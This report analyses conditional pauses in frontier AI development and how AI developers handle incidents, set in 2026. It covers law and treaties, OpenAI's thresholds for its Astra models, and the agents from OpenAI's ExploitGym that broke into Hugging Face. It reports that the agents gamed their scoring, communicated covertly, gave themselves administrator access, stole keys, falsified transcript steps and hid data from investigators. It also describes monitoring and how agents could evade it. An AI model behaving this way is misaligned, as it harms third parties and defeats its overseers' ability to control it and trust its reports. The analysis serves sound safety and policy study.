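American competition law may forbid companies from agreeing on a pause. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could put a joint pause in this category, since rivals would be promising each other not to develop and release products.

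Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. A society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition serves the public. A company that loses such a case may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

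Felstead finds that the features that make a pause effective also make it legally risky. A developer that pauses alone under public pressure runs little risk because it has made no agreement with a rival. A contract with notification duties, inspections and penalties is written evidence of an agreement. A shared auditor reduces the risk because each company signs only with the auditor, but some risk remains because one company's failed test still halts another's work. A law requiring the pause would largely remove the problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

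Other specialists are less worried. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who considers agreements that prevent a catastrophe good for competition and therefore lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on joint safety procedures and treated later releases as a consequence. European law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and cooperation can break it by making products worse. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required.

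In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, because the combination would protect them from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. He may be right about talking, but the law is less clear on promises to stop work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 federal policy statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

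Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, and one recalled that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Many wanted official guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. A shared auditor seems the best candidate for such a letter because its contracts can specify what each company will learn about the others. But the letter would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing.

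### A treaty with a trigger

A national law can't bind developers abroad. Scholefield and colleagues therefore propose a conditional AI safety treaty that would require all participating governments to stop any model that fails an agreed examination. The treaty would cover civilian and military models, and they think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

To decide which models to examine, governments under the treaty would check whether training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, because officials can monitor chips more easily than abilities. Earlier proposals put this threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Scholefield and colleagues leave the figure to a network of national AI safety institutes, which would have to revise it as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes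 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over three years.

The institutes would test each model above the threshold periodically during its development, with access to its inner workings. Auditors would also check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would hold all developers to the same test but pause only the model that failed, whereas coordinated pausing makes all developers stop when one fails. A false alarm under the treaty would therefore harm only one developer, but a rival with a similar model could continue until its own next test.

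Governments would also have to trust one another's results. A country may let only its own institute examine a model's weights, so China would have to accept American findings about American models, and vice versa. Each side could be suspicious of the other's findings, because each institute would be deciding whether to hold back its own country's companies. Joint teams or an international inspectorate could reduce that suspicion, but not the fear of espionage. It would be even harder to decide what to do about a state that refuses to stop a model that has failed its evaluation.

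Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with a limit on compute. This avoids arguments over test results, and the limit takes effect before a dangerous model exists. But it also stops harmless models, and governments would have to accept this before any test had found a danger.

### Developers outside the scheme

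A developer that stays out of a pause gains from it because its rivals have stopped. Members can make staying out less attractive. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud providers write the pause into their terms of service and refuse compute to developers who ignore it, though this would not affect a company with its own data centres. For countries, Scholefield and colleagues favour trade incentives, including having certified states restrict trade in AI products with states that don't enforce the common standards.

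In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought people exaggerated the danger that a pause would let China catch up. They expected pauses to be too short to matter, American export controls to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands, and Chinese companies to have little incentive to build the most capable models. The last reason is much less convincing now. AISI's estimate that openly available models trail the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking also weakens the first. A pause of a few weeks would preserve most of that lead, but a six-month pause could eliminate it.

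The original proposal for scaling policies included an escape clause for this situation. As Painter describes it, a developer could continue past its own limits if it believed that the risk from others was already intolerable and that stopping would make things worse. It would then have to notify the authorities, call for government intervention and tell the public that the danger was immediate. Without such a clause, careful companies might stop while careless ones took the lead. But the clause would also let one reckless outsider end the pause for everybody, which gives every member a motive to find one. It would be safer for an auditor or regulator to decide whether the clause applies than for the company that wants to resume.

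### Wider support or too little, too late

Painter argues that people who doubt the danger should be able to accept a conditional pause, because if they are right and the dangerous capabilities never appear, nobody has to stop. Companies also find it easier to risk future profits than to give up present ones. In a survey of 51 experts cited by Alaga and Schuett, 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for an unconditional six-month pause, yet no company paused. These facts don't show that a conditional scheme would do better in practice, since agreeing with a principle in a survey doesn't commit anyone to act on it.

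The pause may also come too late, because somebody may have stolen the model's weights before it fails an evaluation. Alaga and Schuett concede that a model could be so dangerous that halting its training would not be enough. More frequent tests reduce the risk of pausing too late. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows about 2.4-fold between tests six months apart, but only by about 16% between monthly tests.

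Weak testing is the other main worry, because a developer that finds nothing may continue under an ordinary trigger. Suppose a pause would cost a company $2 billion, and a thorough test would expose a dangerous model 90% of the time and a superficial one 30% of the time. If the model is dangerous, superficial testing saves the company an expected $1.2 billion. A joint pause weakens this motive somewhat, because the company's rivals stop too, so it doesn't fall behind.

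Miotti and Wasil argue that developers should have to prove their models are safe. A company with poor evidence couldn't proceed, so weak testing would no longer be an advantage. But if nobody yet knows how to prove that a powerful model is safe, the rule amounts to an unconditional pause, and sceptics lose their reason to support it. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues also discuss, instead looks for tests so convincing that policymakers would accept a failure as grounds for a pause.

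One possible compromise is to start with tests for danger and require proof of safety only once a model succeeds at every task the testers can set. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards work or that the model can be trusted. Painter warned in early 2025 that developers should prepare to make this case because sufficiently hard tests were becoming difficult to create. For hacking, the developer of GPT-6.2 Astra would already have to make it, because the model succeeded in all 12 attempts on AISI's hardest cyber range.

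## What happened when systems reached the thresholds

OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerous enough to fall under a rule the company had written sixteen months earlier. The rule is part of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a set of if-then commitments that covers help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

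The framework has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the higher threshold, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems that society depends on and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

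OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, because it could do serious damage from inside the company. If OpenAI hasn't yet specified the safeguards and security a Critical model requires, it must halt further development until it does. It hadn't specified them when it published this version in April 2025.

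At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI would therefore write the standard, judge whether it had met it, and decide whether to stop. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch thought the new version clearly better than the old one but said it "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

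### From the first warning to Astra's release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It continued internal work on Astra that met stricter security requirements and paused work that didn't yet meet them. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

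Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores, was also on hold. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

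This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. Karnofsky worried that some developers would build a dangerous system even if a safe one took only 10% more effort. The 20% applies only to monitored work, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a rival that skips the monitoring saves considerable compute.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it said it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Some of the new evidence came from experts who had directed the model at a well-defended browser and operating system. When the browser opened a web page file, Astra's attack broke out of the browser's protective enclosure and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

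OpenAI released Astra within days, but at first it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced hacking work. Vetted defenders were to get access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

Whether OpenAI kept its own rule depends on how one reads it. On a lenient reading it did, because it announced stricter requirements on the day of the warning and stopped whatever didn't meet them. On a strict reading it didn't, because it should have stopped all development of Astra until it had a complete standard for Critical models, but it kept some training going throughout. The framework doesn't specify how detailed the standard must be. It is also unclear whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching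 the threshold that requires a halt. An outside auditor would have answered these questions instead of OpenAI, preferably before August.

OpenAI released Astra because it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. In tests with prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If ten differently worded attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would get through 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also relies on filters outside the model and on closing the accounts of people who misuse it.

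The evidence about Astra's inclination is harder to interpret. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face to test whether models would break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. But in AISI's simulations, published later that month, Astra completed supply-chain attacks far more often than Sol. Both results may be correct, because the situations differed and AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as inclination. However, OpenAI had based its test on an incident it already knew about, and developers can fix a known fault without fixing similar ones elsewhere.

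### Why OpenAI is rewriting the framework

In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dates from 2023, and models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that its writers had only imagined.

A rule that halts development only at Critical would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, the most serious incident OpenAI had seen, and that is a good reason to change it. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, and OpenAI had rated the model High, one level below Critical. Fortune (2026) reports that a second, unnamed model also played a key role. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not cover every test in which a model could use tools.

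However, a company that rewrites a safety rule just as it starts to cost money can also weaken the rule. Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release". According to the technology site tbreak, she asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was very happy to see the pause but said the details and follow-through would matter.

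### Pauses after evaluations and pauses after incidents

The table lists the main pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic from July to November 2026. In each case the company itself decided to stop.

| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack on Hugging Face | Incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
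| OpenAI, 7 August | Evaluation of Astra | Internal Astra work below the new security requirements | Until each job met them |
| OpenAI, August | Both of the above | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Incident | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release of that model | Shelved |
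| Anthropic, November | Neither | Main training of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI stopped whole categories of work in response to the two incidents, but only the jobs that fell short of the new requirements in response to the evaluation of Astra. The broader response to the incidents is understandable, since an incident proves that some safeguard has failed without showing how many others would fail too. But if-then commitments are meant to make developers stop before anything goes wrong, and in 2026 OpenAI stopped more work after a break-in than after a test result.

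The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, but the public first heard a different explanation. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times linked the pause to those incidents in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). In one of them, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

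During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws, moved from one system to another, and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to do this without its monitors noticing. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites depend on, so the pause also made other people's software safer.

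Nobody outside OpenAI confirmed that it was ready to resume. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified the repairs. OpenAI relied on its own judgment that it was ready, whereas most versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme would have required somebody else's approval.

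OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer holding back a finished model because of how it tends to behave. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers, and reports that the company had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had already released a Critical model, so a capability threshold alone would not have led to this decision. Work on the series continued, and by December AISI had published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

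These pauses were short compared with the pace of progress. OpenAI's two general halts in training lasted a total of 25 days. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete grows by about 13% in that time, and by about 23% during a six-week delay. These figures overstate the effect of the pauses, because other work continued. The repairs OpenAI made to its research systems were probably more important, and it could hardly have made them while thousands of agents were using those systems.

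### Anthropic's weaker promise and longer delay

In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's unconditional pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Its only remaining promise to pause applies if other leading developers verifiably do so too, which has little effect until somebody can check what they are doing.

Nine months later, without any such verification, Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei, the company's chief executive, said no incident or specific concern had prompted the decision. He wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of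 one leading model and stopped releasing new ones to the general public.

Anthropic said it had used the time to move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were due to follow, including people who had led work on capabilities. It also said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company was building new computing systems to protect its model weights from theft.

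But no rule required the delay, so the company can end it early. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented these measures as experiments and made no permanent commitment to them. He announced them eleven days after Anthropic went public. The company had raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, and its new shareholders will want it to sell new products.

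The same tension affects Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in capabilities research. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to investors and competition. It also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. The wait slows this improvement only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model, but it gives testers two weeks to examine a new model before it helps build its successor.

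In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the reasoning behind Anthropic's whole approach. Amodei argues that careful developers can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but says that Amodei merely asserts the same of much more powerful ones. Anthropic hopes to set an example of good practice that its rivals will have to match, which it calls a race to the top. To do this, it must stay near the front, which encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Amodei replies that the strategy has worked. Other companies became much more interested in a responsible practice when job candidates told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic.

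### Whether anyone paused because of a rival's result

Under coordinated pausing, if one developer's model failed a test, the other developers would pause too. None of the pauses in the table happened that way. OpenAI acted on its own incidents and tests, and Anthropic said that no particular event had prompted its November delay. OpenAI's August announcement that Astra might be Critical gave every other leading developer a reason to check its own models for the same ability, and some may have done so privately. The consultancy SmarterX suggested that other companies were probably slowing down too, "just quietly". A quiet pause may reduce the danger from one company, but it doesn't give other companies a reason to pause.

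The incidents of 2026 would have been a good occasion for a joint halt, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta blamed a wrongly configured test environment. Google's model hacked three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. If other developers had heard about it in May, they could have inspected their own test environments two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

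Developers also learned about rivals' pauses too late. OpenAI announced its September halt five days after it began and publicly described the restart 22 days after resuming, so a rival could not have matched the exact length of the pause. A shared auditor would have known immediately when the halt began and ended.

The 2025 Preparedness Framework's provision for responding to rivals works in the opposite direction. As *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* explains, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less once the same dangerous ability is available elsewhere, which may be true for a single customer who wants help with an attack. But in the ten-developer example, every additional release adds its own chance of a catastrophe, and the provision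 lets one careless developer lower the standard that more careful developers follow.

### Attempts to slow down together

Employees asked for a joint slowdown before their employers did. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company staff, has over 1,300 signatories, according to SmarterX. In September, Amodei (2026) used the letter's phrase and made the same request in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies must also slow down how quickly they make models more capable. One of his reasons was how quickly AI had advanced since the summer. He acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that would suit it.

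The essay proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry regulate the pace of progress together, and that the United States work with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first proposal. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, so they can see training runs and internal uses that testers of finished models would miss. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices.

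Embedded evaluators could eventually verify whether companies have met the terms of a conditional promise. If METR had staff inside both companies, each could learn from METR whether the other had stopped. But the evaluators currently have no power to stop anything, and the company that admits them can ask them to leave.

The companies' agreement with the White House is broader but requires less. At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising to police their own AI models. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. An audit of internal controls usefully checks whether a company follows its own procedures, but it doesn't set a common threshold at which all six would stop.

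The US government showed no wish to go further. Trump had just agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. This is the prisoner's dilemma argument for continuing, applied to countries instead of companies. As long as the administration holds this view, a joint pause will also lack the authority that Alaga and Schuett thought it would eventually need.

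On 30 November, the leaders of both companies published new proposals. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards and for limits, which people would revise over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Amodei still thought that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wanted the law to block the training or use of any model that reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

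### Laws that require reports

Existing laws mostly require developers to disclose information. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit two of these laws, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act.

The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also fines a developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise gains some legal force once the company publishes it. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, and the maximum fine is trivial compared with the cost of delaying a leading model. The definition of an incident is also fairly narrow. It mainly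 covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, so a test agent that breaks into another company without hurting anyone might not count.

The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to its AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and also asks for outside evaluators, with some exceptions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

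Officials could learn of cases like Google's months earlier through reports of this kind. But the reports go to governments, and none of these laws requires a developer to stop because a competitor's model has failed a test. The reports would support a joint pause only if officials could quickly warn other developers and make them act on the warning.

Amodei's November proposals would add much of what is missing. Leading developers would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new model or using it internally, because a model can do damage long before its release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. He compares this to the rules for aircraft and medicines, and argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores it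 could endanger everyone. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, an issue that divides Washington. His essay leaves the values of the capability thresholds to a qualified agency.

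## Stopping a system that is already running

A pause can prevent the next training run or release, but it does not stop a system that is already breaking into other people's computers. Security teams have a routine for ordinary break-ins. The American standards agency NIST, whose guide Gruetzemacher draws on, divides it into four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. An AI system is harder to deal with because it may be running in many places at once, and its owner may not know what it is doing. Responders have to notice the system, work out whose it is, find the computers it runs on, cut its access, remove its copies, restore the services they shut down, and confirm that nothing remains.

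The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is unusually well documented because the victim, the developer and an outside investigator all published accounts. OpenAI was testing models with ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fake a pass.

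*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions, the last on 13 July. Most of the other times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The last column shows the number of days since the agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|
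| Agents first obtain internal data | 11 July, 04:38 | 0 |
| Last recorded action, on the day Hugging Face cut their access | 13 July, 14:14 | 2.4 |
| Security alert at OpenAI | 19 July, 12:03 | 8.3 |
| OpenAI begins stopping the test runs | 19 July, 17:37 | 8.5 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 20 July | 9 |
| Staff report the main model's whole family shut down | 23 July | 12 |
| OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model | 29 July | 18 |

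### Noticing the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents overloaded the server that held their messages, and responders discovered that the agents had given themselves administrator access to it. Incident managers still did not realise that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

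The decision on 27 June looks like the most avoidable mistake. Ending a test run wastes some computing time, and the company can start the run again the next day. Suppose stopping it costs $50,000 and a real intrusion would cost $5 million. By the rule given earlier for acting on a test result, stopping makes sense if the chance of a real intrusion is above about 1%, so a responder should stop the run even if they think the alarm is probably harmless. People on call often want stronger evidence than that, because a colleague whose experiment they interrupt will complain the same day, while nobody sees the harm they prevented.

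Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of a language model that sorts its security signals from the daily noise. A combination of those signals revealed the break-in, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of a later report, adds that several layers of Hugging Face's defences had produced signals during the attack, but nobody put them together or raised their priority in time.

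The busiest day of the attack was a Saturday. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. A company that left a Saturday alert until Monday would respond too late to stop an attacker that fast. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

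The agents also did damage in the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert on 19 July and its first attempt to stop the runs. By then they were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and in those hours they read 956 stored passwords and keys, took full control of a machine and created another administrator account. Some of the stolen keys belonged to the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a longer delay might have made the agents harder to detect.

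If staff had followed OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dealing with severe alerts, they would have paused the runs by about 13:00, well before the agents read the stored keys at 14:43. This assumes the 12:03 alert took another 30 minutes to reach them, the longest delay the company now aims to allow. OpenAI also estimates that its present monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this estimate, and the alarm of 27 June reached a responder without ending the run.

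### Working out whose agents they were

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out, but not which model they used or who was running them. It thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated, or an openly available one without safeguards. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attackers had reached its data.

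The two companies discovered the connection almost by accident. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files that its agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their records. Each company had had part of the evidence for days. They could have made the connection sooner if developers and victims routinely exchanged lists of stolen passwords and suspicious server names after an attack.

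A government under attack might not wait seven days for an answer. RAND ran its exercise about rogue AI agents four times, and participants favoured very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. The responses were also incompatible. For example, advisers who blame China might recommend a retaliatory cyberattack, but that would make it much harder to ask for China's help, which the president might need to search data centres there if a rogue AI was responsible.

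People playing a role don't have to live with the consequences, so the exercise is weak evidence about what a real government would choose. But it does suggest that much depends on attribution, and Hugging Face's first announcement shows how little a technically skilled victim may know three days after an attack ends.

### Finding the computers and cutting access

An agent's commands may run on computers far from the ones that run its model. The models ran on OpenAI's hardware, while many of the commands ran in a workspace that somebody had rented from Modal, a cloud company. The agents passed instructions and files through public websites. From outside, Hugging Face saw many short-lived machines, and noze reports that the agents used more than a hundred single-use web addresses for their instructions. Even closing all of these addresses would have left the models running. Only OpenAI could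 end the runs, so nobody could deliberately stop the models until OpenAI realised the problem was its own.

A victim can protect itself without knowing who the attacker is. Hugging Face cut the agents' network access on 13 July, closed the flaws they had used and replaced the stolen passwords. METR found in the agents' transcripts that they lost access to Hugging Face's systems that day, which supports this account.

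However, the attack had weakened a day earlier for another reason. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the central coordinators that METR had identified. METR doesn't know why, but according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, it suspects that an outside process ended the runs, not that the agents used up their budgets. OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, so the shutdown was probably not a response to the attack. The number of recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day. Hugging Face's responders may therefore have faced a much weaker attack than if those runs had continued.

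OpenAI broadened its measures as it learned more. It first stopped the ExploitGym runs already under way, then blocked the evaluation from starting anywhere in the company. It temporarily cut off all outbound network access for its research workloads, and eventually removed the message server from that environment. These steps interrupted a lot of legitimate research, which is one reason companies hesitate to take them. OpenAI says it is building a tool to halt runs across the company by type of agent or task, so that a responder who suspects one group of agents doesn't have to shut down everything else.

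### Removing copies and restoring services

OpenAI still controlled the weights, which made its task far easier than hunting for an escaped system. According to noze's second article, an OpenAI researcher said that the machines the agents took over were separate from the clusters with access to the weights. OpenAI moved its copies of the main model to restricted storage and removed the ones that researchers had been using. But six days after staff reported that the whole model family was shut down, they found another version still running, which had attracted little attention because hardly anyone used it. An investigator searching other people's computers for every running version will need much longer than a company searching its own data centres.

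Responders also have to decide what counts as a copy. On 25 July OpenAI also stopped models derived from the main one, because they might behave the same way. But an unrelated model can cause trouble using files the first one left behind. The agents on 19 July included some that ran on a different model, and they found a stolen signing key and the code for using it among files left by the earlier agents. With these they could issue themselves new administrator passes at any time, even if the original model had been deleted.

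The clearest example of restoring services too soon came before the attack on Hugging Face. After the overload in early July, OpenAI took the compromised message server offline, repaired the flaw it had found and had a rebuilt server running by 6 July. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Within about a day the agents were back on the internet, and later on 8 July they had a new message board. OpenAI had repaired the server but had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for ways around restrictions. This is roughly the relapse Gruetzemacher expects when responders lift restrictions too early.

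That tendency may have been in the weights. OpenAI notes that the agents that built the new message board came from a model trained while earlier message boards and unintended internet access were available. If the model learned from that experience to look for other agents, rebuilding the server could not have removed the tendency. After an ordinary break-in, by contrast, wiping the machine and fixing the flaw usually keeps the intruder from getting back in.

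Hugging Face rebuilt its affected machines, compared its published software with the expected versions, and found no unauthorised changes. A repository used by much of the AI industry has to make this check especially carefully, because one altered package could spread a problem to thousands of other companies after the attackers had gone.

### Confirming that nothing remains

Investigators normally reconstruct an attack from records, but AI agents may be able to alter them. METR found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined contained at least one falsified step, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents did this to deceive the scoring system. METR saw only small, obvious tests of the technique, but a well-executed falsification would have been much harder to find. The sensible precaution is to keep records on machines the agents cannot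 write to.

Agents can also hide information in records that investigators do have. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys because the agents had scrambled the rest. The investigators recovered the rest once they worked out the scrambling method. A team that stopped after the first search would have left most of the stolen keys valid.

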